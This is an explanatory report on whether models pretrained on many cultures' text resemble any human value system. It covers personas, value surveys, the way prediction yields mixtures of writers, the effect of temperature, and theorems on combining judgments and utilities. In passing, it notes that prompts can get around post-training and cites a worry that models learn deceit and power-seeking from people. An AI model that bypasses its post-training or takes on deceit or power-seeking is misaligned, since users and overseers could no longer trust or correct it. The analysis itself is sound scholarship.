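# Do language models trained on many cultures resemble any actual human value system?

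## Pretraining, emulation and the argument in outline

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets its abilities from a very large body of writing by people who disagree with one another. Some are devout and others secular, and some put the family before the individual while others do the reverse. Suppose a woman of twenty-four has a job offer in another city, her father has told her to stay, and she asks a model whether a daughter should obey her father. The people who wrote the training text would give her different answers, so whose answer does the model produce?

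A language model trained on writing from many cultures might answer a question about values as one group would, as the largest group would, or in a way that none of the writers would accept. One argument about AI and human values starts from the last possibility. According to this argument, training on everybody's writing produces a composite that is incoherent or belongs to nobody, so a copy of one human mind would better approximate human values. This is an argument against the common hope that a model trained on human writing already has human values.

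### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the word that actually came next a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers from the company that makes Claude, compares the resulting model to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". Researchers call the model at this stage a base model.

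Models learn about values through that procedure, though nothing in it refers to them, because it is hard to predict what people will write without some idea of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what Linda and David each want and what the story's implied author is trying to do. Similarly, the next post in a forum thread about strict fathers depends on who is posting. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a character that a model can write as, which may come from a real person, from fiction, or from stories about AI systems.

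A base model is an unreliable adviser because, given the daughter's question, it might answer, but it might equally continue with three more questions or the rest of an advice column. Post-training is the later stage that turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust it so that helpful, accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly refines one of the many personas made available by pretraining. A woman who types her question into a commercial product therefore gets a reply from the Assistant, whose values the company has worked on.

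The argument is about pretraining. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) explains that this stage might matter more than post-training because the model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning here, along with "whichever values happen to be implicit in the raw pre-training data". The paper describes post-training as a thin layer that users can get around with the right prompt.

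### What a value system is

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed one of the most widely used descriptions of human values. His *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
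| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their expectations | Conservation |
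| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The circular arrangement makes this a theory rather than a list. An act that serves one value tends to serve its neighbours too, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) describes this arrangement as central to the theory. The later *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues) divides the circle into 19 values instead of ten. It treats the circle as a continuum of motives, so the number of values is partly a matter of convenience.

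In these terms, a value system is a set of priorities among values that guides a person's or a group's judgments across situations. The father and the daughter can recognise all ten values and still have different value systems, because they rank them differently. Conformity and tradition favour staying, while self-direction and stimulation favour taking the job. Benevolence could support either choice, depending on who needs looking after.

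The conflict also occurs within each person. *Understanding values*, an i2Insights article (Schwartz, 2022), states that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and that clashes such as tradition against hedonism are nearly universal. It explains that people live with this by pursuing competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. The daughter can keep her father's religious holidays and also take the job, but taking it means disobeying him.

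The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international research programme that has asked people about their priorities since 1981, when the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started it as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. Interviewers have put its main questionnaire to representative samples in more than 120 societies. Researchers who want a human baseline for language models usually use Wave 7. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German archive that distributes the data, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for that wave. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, Wave 7 closed with an update in April 2024 that included data for India and Uzbekistan.

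GESIS summarises the questions as covering moral, religious, social, political, occupational and family values. Many have stayed the same since the early 1980s. Some come close to the daughter's problem. In one, respondents choose which qualities children should learn at home, and the list includes both independence and obedience. The WVS records answers to particular questions, whereas Schwartz's theory, which is separate from the survey, proposes motives behind such answers.

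### What an emulated mind would be

Here, an emulation is a program that reproduces a particular person's mind closely enough to judge and act as that person would. The usual proposal is to scan a brain and run the result on a computer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines the research goal as emulating "the algorithmic structure of the brain that produces intelligence in humans". The post *LLMs could be as conscious as human emulations, potentially* describes an emulation as someone you could meet only over a video call, who talks, remembers, makes friends, and has hobbies and dislikes.

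Nobody has emulated a human being, so this report uses emulation as a standard of comparison. If the woman put her question to an emulation of her grandmother, she would get her grandmother's answer, whatever the rest of the world thought about fathers.

### The hope

People who expect language models to carry human values often describe them in terms of growth and descent. Anthropic contrasts AI assistants with ordinary software because developers "grow" them from vast amounts of data rather than program them line by line. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its model, describes Claude as having "emerged primarily from a vast wealth of human experience" and concludes that Claude may be humanlike in many ways. The same passage denies that Claude is a human or a "digital human".

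*The Soul of the Writer* quotes a stronger claim, with which it disagrees, that all the behaviours of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "hold up a mirror to the human soul". The claim does capture the hope in its most optimistic form. On this view, pretraining takes in both the moral wisdom and the cruelty in human writing, and post-training can then draw out the better part. Nobody has to write down a theory of the good for the model, because it has already absorbed the material it needs.

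Two ideas make this more than a metaphor. One concerns what a text predictor learns. Under simulator theory, which LessWrong's *Simulator Theory* outlines for that online forum's readers, a model trained on a large corpus simulates the process that produced the corpus, and one can take that process to be the people who did the writing. So to get good at predicting human text is to get good at simulating humans. (Simulating many people is still not the same as being one of them, as If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, from the website of a book on AI risk, insists.)

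The other idea, from *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), is that people reason about values mainly in language, and that the important structure is the web of associations among linguistic concepts. Culture and a person's own history are the main influences on that web. A separate reward system in the brain can then mark particular concepts as good or bad. If this is right, a program that learns the associations among words like "father", "duty" and "freedom" is learning a good part of what human values consist of.

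People who hold this hope do not have to claim that a model keeps everything in its training data. Princeton AI Blog's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* describes language models as lossy compressions of their training data. A lossy compression, like a small image file made from a large photograph, discards detail but keeps enough to rebuild an approximation. According to the blog, tens of terabytes of raw text become a model on the order of gigabytes, which can still recall specific facts and answer questions that were not in its training data.

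*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* (an "em" is an emulated person) comes close to treating the compression of text as the compression of minds. The post takes the view that brain emulation from first principles isn't happening, but observes that language models have turned out fairly humanlike despite their alien architecture. It proposes training a network on recordings from brain implants as the fastest route to human-level AI whose goals match people's. On this view, text and brain recordings are both evidence about the human mind, though text is easier to collect and less informative.

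The argument tested here is that the ideal way to put human values into a machine would be to copy a human mind. Nobody can do that, so pretraining serves as a substitute. It copies minds badly, from what people have written, but the hope is that the result is still recognisably human, though blurred.

### The argument against it

Critics who share the ideal of copying a mind can still deny that pretraining is a rough version of it. One has to assemble their argument from several authors, who do not all agree with one another:

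1. The text comes from populations whose values differ.
2. Training combines these values into one composite.
3. A composite of differing value systems is either incoherent or held by nobody.
4. An emulation of one person has neither fault.
5. So pretraining misses human values in a way that more text does not repair.

"Incoherent" here means that the judgments contradict one another, or that the preferences run in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. A model would be incoherent if it told the daughter on Monday that duty to parents outranks a career, and on Tuesday, with the facts unchanged, that it does not. Values can also be consistent but held by nobody. A composite might consistently advise her to obey her father about where she lives and ignore him about religion, though there may be no family or community with those priorities.

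For premise 1, the observation that values differ is easy to find, but authors tend to apply it to people other than the writers of training text. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, discusses Anthropic's constitution and points out, with Claude's users in mind, that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony above individual autonomy. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* comes closer to the training text. It describes language models as "distilled from humans" and argues that evolution has left no human fully aligned with any other, since each has self-interested aims. If so, values differ between individuals as well as between cultures. Its author worries, however, about models learning habits such as deceit and power-seeking from us, which is a separate issue from whether our values combine.

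Aydin and colleagues state Premise 2 explicitly. They write that pretraining exposes a model to "a wild mix of authors" and that nothing in the process encourages a single "I" to form. The result is "a chimera made up of all authors" who contributed. In the same passage, they say that the right context can get the model to emulate any one of these personas, but Premise 2 omits this ability.

Aydin and colleagues also supply the "incoherent" half of premise 3. They describe pretrained models as a "chaotic blend of perspectives" with no commitment to any core set of values, and they complain that scraps of text without context leave models with inconsistent value connotations. They don't say that the blend belongs to nobody. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on how to build an AI that wants what a given person wants, comes closest to supporting that half. It says that your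 values "do not and cannot exist in your absence", and dismisses shared "human values" as Platonism, meaning belief in an abstract object that exists apart from any actual person. If values exist only as some person's values, then a composite that belongs to nobody is not a human value system. The essay never applies its view to pretrained models, so this inference is the argument's addition.

The same essay is the main source for premise 4. It offers the emulation as an "existence proof" that a more capable agent can share the aims of a less capable one. If a person's brain is scanned and the copy is run faster, the copy will still want to protect the same family and friends and to see the same problems solved. The author is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and thinks near-perfect agreement is possible for some people but not for all. The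 essay suggests that emulation may be essentially the only example of such shared aims. These claims concern only whether the copy's values match the original's. Premise 4 also needs one person's values to be coherent, which is an addition to the essay's argument.

Premise 5 is the conclusion, and neither Aydin and colleagues nor the essay on uploading draws it. It depends on distinguishing two possible problems with a model's representation of human values. One is gaps, because some people wrote little and some things were never written down. A larger and more varied collection of text would help with that. It would not help if the problem comes from combining many authors, since it would only add more authors to the combination.

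The two main sources propose opposite responses to this conclusion. Aydin and colleagues want to keep pretraining but rewrite the text. They would recast the whole corpus as the experience of a single reader, so that *Moby Dick* becomes a book that "I" am reading today. They would also order the corpus from simple material to hard moral dilemmas, with the chosen values present from the first word. The uploading essay proposes training a program from scratch to imitate one individual, with help from data from that person's brain. It warns that starting from a big pretrained model is less safe, because a program trained from scratch probably won't begin much smarter than the person it imitates.

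## Whether a text predictor learns an average, a mixture or a majority

According to Premise 2, training combines the writers' conflicting values into one composite. "Combines" could mean several things, and only some of them are a problem for the hope. A small example shows how these meanings differ.

Suppose the training text comes in equal parts from three populations, A, B and C. The questions are whether a grown daughter owes her father obedience (p), whether she should choose her own work (q), and whether both claims are true. People in A accept both claims, perhaps because they think a good father leaves careers alone. People in B accept only obedience, and people in C accept only free choice.

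| | p: she owes obedience | q: she should choose her own work | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | yes | yes | yes |
| Population B | yes | no | no |
| Population C | no | yes | no |
| Share answering yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Most common answer | yes | yes | no |

Each population's answers are consistent. The row of shares is the average profile, the mean of everybody's answers to each question. A person with this profile would be two-thirds in favour of obedience, and nobody in the example is. The bottom row is the majority composite, which takes the most common answer to each question separately. Those answers are yes to p, yes to q and no to both together, a contradiction that no one in the example believes. Theorems about combining judgments show that this problem is not limited to the example. A mixture, by contrast, keeps the three answer patterns separate and gives each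 a weight, here one third.

### What prediction error rewards

During pretraining, the penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the mean penalty, which is called cross-entropy.

On p alone, where two thirds of writers say yes, a model that puts 90% on "yes" has a loss of 0.15 bits (using base-2 logarithms) when the writer says yes and 3.32 bits when the writer says no, for an average loss of 1.21 bits. A model that puts 50% on "yes" has a loss of 1 bit. The lowest possible average loss is 0.92 bits, which a model reaches by putting exactly two thirds on "yes". The average of the writers' views is also two thirds, but the model's figure estimates how often writers say yes and doesn't measure how strongly anyone believes p.

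The difference matters once a document contains all three answers. Only three sequences of answers occur in the text, one for each population. A model that gives each sequence a third of the probability has a loss of 1.58 bits per document. A model that has every question's share exactly right but treats the answers as unrelated has a loss of three times 0.92, or 2.75 bits, because it assigns probability to combinations that nobody writes. So training pushes towards a model that has learned which answers go together.

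The general formula for the best predictor is

P(text) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(text)

where Pᵢ(text) is the probability that population i would write the passage, wᵢ is that population's share of the training text, and Σ means adding up over all populations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start from the version with equal weights and point out that the function with the lowest cross-entropy is this mixture itself. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, show why nothing else does as well. The expected loss of any predictor equals the mixture's loss plus a term for the distance between the two, and that term is zero only when they agree.

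### How earlier text narrows the weights

The weights wᵢ apply before the model receives any text. As text comes in, the ideal predictor updates them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each population's initial weight by the probability that this population would have written the text so far, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Using context this way to narrow down who is writing is called conditioning.

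In the example, a first answer of "yes" to p rules out C and leaves A and B equally likely, so the probability of "yes" to q drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If the answer to q is "yes", the writer must be from A and the combined answer will be "yes". If it is "no", the writer must be from B and the combined answer will be "no". If the first answer is "no" instead, the writer must be from C. Each population's answers appear a third of the time, and the contradictory row never appears.

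Real populations overlap, so one sentence seldom rules anyone out, but the evidence from successive sentences multiplies. If every sentence in a passage is twice as likely to come from B as from A, ten sentences favour B by 1,024 to 1. This is why a good predictor continues a long passage by one author in that author's manner.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write more. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the authors who believed everything. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the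 fifth proposition could identify the kind of author 98% of the time. The network had learned a mixture, and it reproduced the authors with contradictory beliefs as faithfully as the consistent ones.

More recent experiments have measured this updating. Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, on unlabelled sequences drawn equally from three artificial families. After four symbols, their four-layer networks were within about 0.005 bits of a predictor that updates the three families' weights exactly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports similarly close tracking on two other controlled tasks. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues had already supplied some of the theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), with a proof for artificial documents drawn from a mixture of sources.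 Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the ideal predictor's losses does not prove that a network computes the families' weights internally.

Several writers remain possible until the context settles which one is writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot picks no object at the start and ends by naming one that fits the answers it has given. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a teaching tool that lets students rewind such a game and run it again, and the same history can lead to a different object. Similarly, a model that has written only "yes" to p could still go on as A or as B.

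*Are language models rational?* (2024) concludes that a model that properly captures text from the internet should have incoherent beliefs, because that text contradicts itself. Andreas had already denied that the model as a whole believes anything, because "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". In one sense both are right, since a single document can be consistent even though everything the model might write, taken together, is as contradictory as the web.

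### When nothing identifies the writer

If each question is asked in a fresh conversation, no answer can influence the next. Every answer then comes from the full mixture, so the probability of a set of three answers is the product of their separate shares.

| p | q | p and q | Probability | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 | A |
| yes | no | no | 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 | B |
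| no | yes | no | 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 | C |
| no | no | no | 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27 | consistent, but nobody's |
| yes | yes | no | 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27 | contradictory |
| yes | no | yes | 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27 | contradictory |
| no | yes | yes | 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/27 | contradictory |
| no | no | yes | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 | contradictory |

The answers match an actual population with probability 12/27, are consistent but match no actual population with probability 2/27, and contradict each other with probability 13/27, or nearly half the time. This is the chimera that Aydin and colleagues describe, though the same model never produced a contradiction within one conversation. The composite appears when the context does not identify a writer and someone reads the separate answers as if one person had given them.

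Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents have run into this problem. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained models on answers to a 21-item scale of human values from the European Social Survey. One version answered each item separately, and another was given its own earlier answers. They used Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, to check whether related answers went together as they do in people. For one of their two models, on groups of items left out of training, alpha differed from the human figure by an average of 0.363 when the model answered items separately and 0.084 when it was given its earlier answers.

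The repaired version, which saw its earlier answers, was less accurate about how many people choose each option, and on this survey its complete answer patterns were also slightly further from the human ones. Huang and colleagues combined the advantages of both approaches by generating whole questionnaires and then reweighting them until the share for each option was correct.

A real model's predictions may not fit any single mixture. In an exact mixture, question order doesn't affect how often each combination of answers occurs. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for survey answers. Wu and Xiao reversed the question order in two sets of three questions about American respondents, and the simulated population changed both times.

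They also found a case where context shifted the model's estimate much too far. For the whole population, Jev estimated that 61% see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, close to the survey figure of 63%. For men who described themselves as having traditional values, it estimated 16%, while the survey figure was 56%. The evidence covers selected yes-or-no questions and one version of one model. Still, it fits earlier findings, reviewed in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), that simulated samples vary too little and caricature the groups they represent. So a model conditioned on the right population can still exaggerate that population's views.

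### Temperature and the majority answer

A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software running it chooses a word using those probabilities and a setting called the sampling temperature, τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, so "yes" leads "no" by 2 to 1 on question p. At τ = 0.5 the lead becomes 4 to 1, so the software picks "yes" 80% of the time, and at τ = 0.25 it becomes 16 to 1, or 94%. As τ approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable answer approaches 100%.

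When the three questions are asked in separate conversations, lowering the temperature from τ = 1 to τ = 0.5 raises the chance of a contradiction from 48% to 58%. At τ = 0 a contradiction is certain, because the model always gives the majority answer to each question and those answers contradict each other.

Within one conversation at temperature zero, by contrast, the model's answers are consistent, but they leave out some people's views, and whose views they leave out depends on the order in which someone happens to ask the questions. Suppose p comes first. The model answers yes, which rules out C and leaves A and B tied, and its later answers match one or the other. If q comes first, the answer rules out B instead, and if the combined question comes first, it rules out A.

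Models' answers seem to narrow in a similar way in practice, though temperature is unlikely to be the only cause. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared two ways of asking models, including Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet, about World Values Survey questions. When the models gave a single answer per respondent, the spread of answers differed from the human spread by 0.23 to 0.38 on the study's measure. When they stated the whole distribution, the gap was 0.037 to 0.046. The models evidently contained information about human disagreement, but most of it was missing from their single answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that written-out reasoning also narrows the range of answers in a consumer survey, apparently because it commits the model to one justification. Post-training could narrow commercial assistants' answers further.

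### When the majority beats every individual

In some fields the majority answer is better than any individual's. Zhang and colleagues showed this with chess. They took a collection of about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained networks only on games by players below a chosen rating. At a temperature near zero, the networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, higher than any player they had learned from.

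At τ = 1 this cannot happen in their setting, because the mixture's expected score is the mean of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best of them. Low temperature changes that because weak players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets a few votes while the sound move gets many. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

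The network with a limit of 1,500 did not outplay its teachers. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' games were less varied, and they measured less variety in common positions. They claim only that low temperature removes errors, and they offer no evidence that it produces ideas the experts lacked.

The majority vote works only if errors are independent. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained models on statements about fictional people and places by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent errors, a model at temperature zero got more than 80% of the facts right. If the experts share a misconception, the vote repeats it. A model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know, because it then gives more weight to those who know more about the topic.

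*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. The training text contained each mathematical problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, that fell to 48.8%, roughly what copying the frequencies in the training text would produce. Smaller models did not favor the correct solutions in either case. Errors from one differently constructed false rule did receive somewhat less probability, so making errors consistent does not always stop a model from favoring the correct solutions.

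Differences in values look more like the consistent rule than the scattered blunders, because people in B share their rejection of free choice. The effect of a low temperature therefore depends on the context. If the context shows that the writer is from B, the vote is among B's writers. It removes their individual slips, and the result might state B's values more clearly than most people in B could. If the context doesn't show where the writer is from, the same setting discards a whole population's convictions as though they were noise. In chess, the results of games show whether the vote helped, but A, B and C would each score a vote about values differently.

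The shift of weight towards informed writers also applies poorly to values. The people who write most about chess openings or contract law may well know most about them, but those who write most about obedience to fathers could be preachers, or daughters who left home, and neither group represents everyone with a father.

"Majority vote" is also a loose description, because the votes are counted by wording rather than by view. Suppose 60% of writers would tell the daughter to take the job, in three equally common wordings that each start with a different word, and 40% would tell her to obey, always in the same words. Each wording of the majority view has a probability of only 20%, so at temperature zero the model produces the advice to obey. Krestnikov found that the same splitting had distorted a common test of whether models favor the truth. When the wrong answers came in many forms, the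 correct answer easily beat any one of them, even if they were just as probable in total.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The mixture formula describes the best possible predictor, and a finite network may fall short of it. Feder and Urbanke also ran a harder test in which each symbol encoded a hidden pair of values, and the code changed between sequences. After 1,024 symbols, their two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came close to the ideal. The populations behind ordinary text are similarly hidden, since it is rarely clear from a document what sort of person wrote it. A model that is too small or undertrained might therefore pool writers whom a better model would distinguish. This is an extrapolation from networks with at most 26 million parameters and alphabets of at most 64 symbols. Feder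 and Urbanke also warn that there is no exact ideal to approach when the training data do not come from a stable set of sources.

The weight wᵢ is a share of text, not of people, so a small group that publishes constantly in a widely used language outweighs a large group that posts little. A sermon that appears a hundred times in the training collection counts a hundred times unless someone removes the copies. Rules that discard pages for poor style or offensive content lower the weight of the people who tend to write such pages. Only measurement can show how much these effects skew the answers of actual models.

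Context can partly make up for a low weight. If a population wrote one thousandth of the text, and each sentence of a passage is again twice as likely to appear in that population's text as in the rest, then after ten sentences the odds that the passage came from that population are about even. But a bare question gives the model no such passage, so it will answer as that population would about one time in a thousand.

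Bayes' rule multiplies a population's old weight by the evidence, so a weight of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. The ideal predictor therefore treats a person from a population that wrote nothing as some blend of the populations that did write. Feder and Urbanke measured an artificial version of this by giving their networks sequences from outside the training family. After 1,024 symbols, the networks still had an excess loss of about 2.3 bits per symbol, close to the 2.24 that in theory would remain however long the sequence ran. If a woman from a village that left no writing described her life to such a predictor for pages, it would still predict her next sentence from what other people had written, including any outsiders who had written about her village.

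## What is kept and what is broken when value systems are combined

Premise 3 is that a composite of differing value systems is either incoherent or held by nobody. The majority composite in the three-population example was incoherent, but that may have been because the example was unusual or because each question was voted on separately. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied which ways of combining people's views give consistent results for more than two centuries. Their theorems show that some methods eventually produce contradictions, while others avoid them but lack some other desirable property.

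### Preferences that run in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the oldest of these problems in 1785. Suppose three relatives discuss whether the daughter with the job offer should stay at home, take the job and come back every weekend, or move away for good.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | stay | weekends | move |
| Aunt | weekends | move | stay |
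| Brother | move | stay | weekends |

The brother dislikes half measures, and all three people have ordinary rankings. The grandmother and the brother prefer staying to weekends, the grandmother and the aunt prefer weekends to moving, and the aunt and the brother prefer moving to staying. But these two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so whichever option the family picks, two of the three would rather have another.

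If the training text came mostly from people like these three, in equal numbers, a model at temperature zero would reproduce the circle when asked to make the three comparisons in separate conversations. Disagreement alone is not enough to cause this. If the brother ranked weekends second, weekends would beat both alternatives and the circle would disappear.

### Judgments that bear on one another

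Condorcet's circle is about rankings. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved a related result about yes-or-no judgments. They considered any rule that takes in everybody's judgments and returns a single set of judgments for the group, and they asked three things of it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views, provided each person's own views are rational.
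- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The group's judgments must also be complete (the group reaches a verdict on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all these conditions if the questions include two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

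The proof for three people uses one person from each of the three populations. Two of them accept that a daughter owes obedience, two accept that she should choose her own work, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Since exactly two people accept each claim, anonymity and systematicity require the group to reach the same verdict on all three. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the first two claims are both true, although it has rejected each of them.

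This proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so a rule that requires two thirds of the votes fails too. But the theorem guarantees failure only for some combination of views, not every one. A group can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the requirements.

| What the group gives up | What it does instead | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Admits only views that line up along one dimension | It has no safe procedure when views don't line up |
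| Anonymity | Adopts one person's judgments | Nobody else's views count |
| Systematicity | Votes on some claims and deduces the rest | It can overrule the majority on what it deduces |
| Completeness | Accepts only claims with very wide support | Many questions get no answer |

People can sometimes be ordered from left to right so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that, with an odd number of people, the majority's judgments are then exactly those of the person in the middle. This majority composite is therefore coherent and held by somebody, so neither half of premise 3 is true of it. The three populations can't be ordered this way. Population A has to be between B and C to keep the supporters of each duty together, but then the only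 people who accept both duties are in the middle, with people who don't on either side.

Giving up systematicity can even lead a group to approve something that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if and only if the danger is serious, the device works, and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the group votes on the conditions and deduces its decision from the results, it approves the sacrifice. The group's judgments are consistent, but no member holds all of them, so in this case repairing the first fault in premise 3 produces the second.

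A model that answers each question in a new conversation at temperature zero comes close to meeting List and Pettit's conditions. It can learn from text with any combination of views, it doesn't favour particular writers by name, and its answer to a question depends on how the writers divide over that question. The match is only approximate because the model counts passages instead of people, and different wordings of the same view can split its support. So for some populations, the model's separate answers will contradict one another.

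Within one conversation, the model's answers violate systematicity because earlier answers constrain later ones. This resembles voting on premises, except that the user determines the premises by choosing what to ask first. At a temperature of one, an ideal predictor avoids List and Pettit's impossibility result in a different way. Their rule has to return one set of judgments for the whole group, whereas the predictor in effect picks a writer at random and continues with all of that writer's judgments, so its answers are as consistent as that writer's.

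### Adding up strengths of preference

Votes don't measure how much people care. The grandmother may be desperate for the daughter to stay while the brother barely minds. Economists represent strength of preference by giving each outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, a person with expected-utility preferences multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. They prefer the option with the highest total.

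In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three assumptions hold. Each person has expected-utility preferences, the group has them too, and the group respects the Pareto principle. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay for general readers, explains the principle as always preferring a state that is better for at least one person and worse for no one.

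A sum of this kind can't run in a circle, because numbers don't. Give the three relatives these utilities:

| | Stay | Weekends | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Aunt | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Brother | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Sum if the grandmother counts double | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the family now has a clear order of preference. With equal weights, moving comes first and staying last. If the grandmother counts double, the order reverses. The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine them. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person would judge a society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it (quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*). Other economists dispute whether the sum measures welfare at all and whether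 it ignores how fairly welfare is distributed. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces both debates back to the theorem.

Harsanyi's result shows that different values can be combined without contradiction. The average of the three relatives' utilities gives a coherent set of preferences, even though no relative has those preferences. But a base model doesn't average utilities. Pretraining adds up the probabilities of pieces of text, and a writer who cares intensely counts for more only by writing more. Nobody chooses the weights, which depend on how much text each group happened to produce.

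### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given. In real disagreements, people often differ both in what they want and in what they expect to happen, and then adding up their utilities no longer works. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) illustrates this with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Not fighting has a value of 0 for both.

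| | Value if the first wins | Value if the second wins | Chance that the first wins | Expected value of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

Two gentlemen want to fight because each expects to win. Averaging their values and averaging their beliefs produces a preference not to fight, even though both men want to.

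Adding the two expected values would respect that wish, because 0.10 and 0.85 make 0.95. But this total doesn't correspond to any single set of values. Dietrich separates two ways the second gentleman could win. He might be the stronger man, to which the two gentlemen give probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, or he might have the better weapon, to which they give 0.10 and 0.70. If he is stronger, his victory adds 0.05 × (−5) + 0.15 × 1 = −0.10 to the total. If he has the better weapon, it adds 0.10 × (−5) + 0.70 × 1 = 0.20. The group would therefore count the same man's death as a loss in the first case and a gain in the second.

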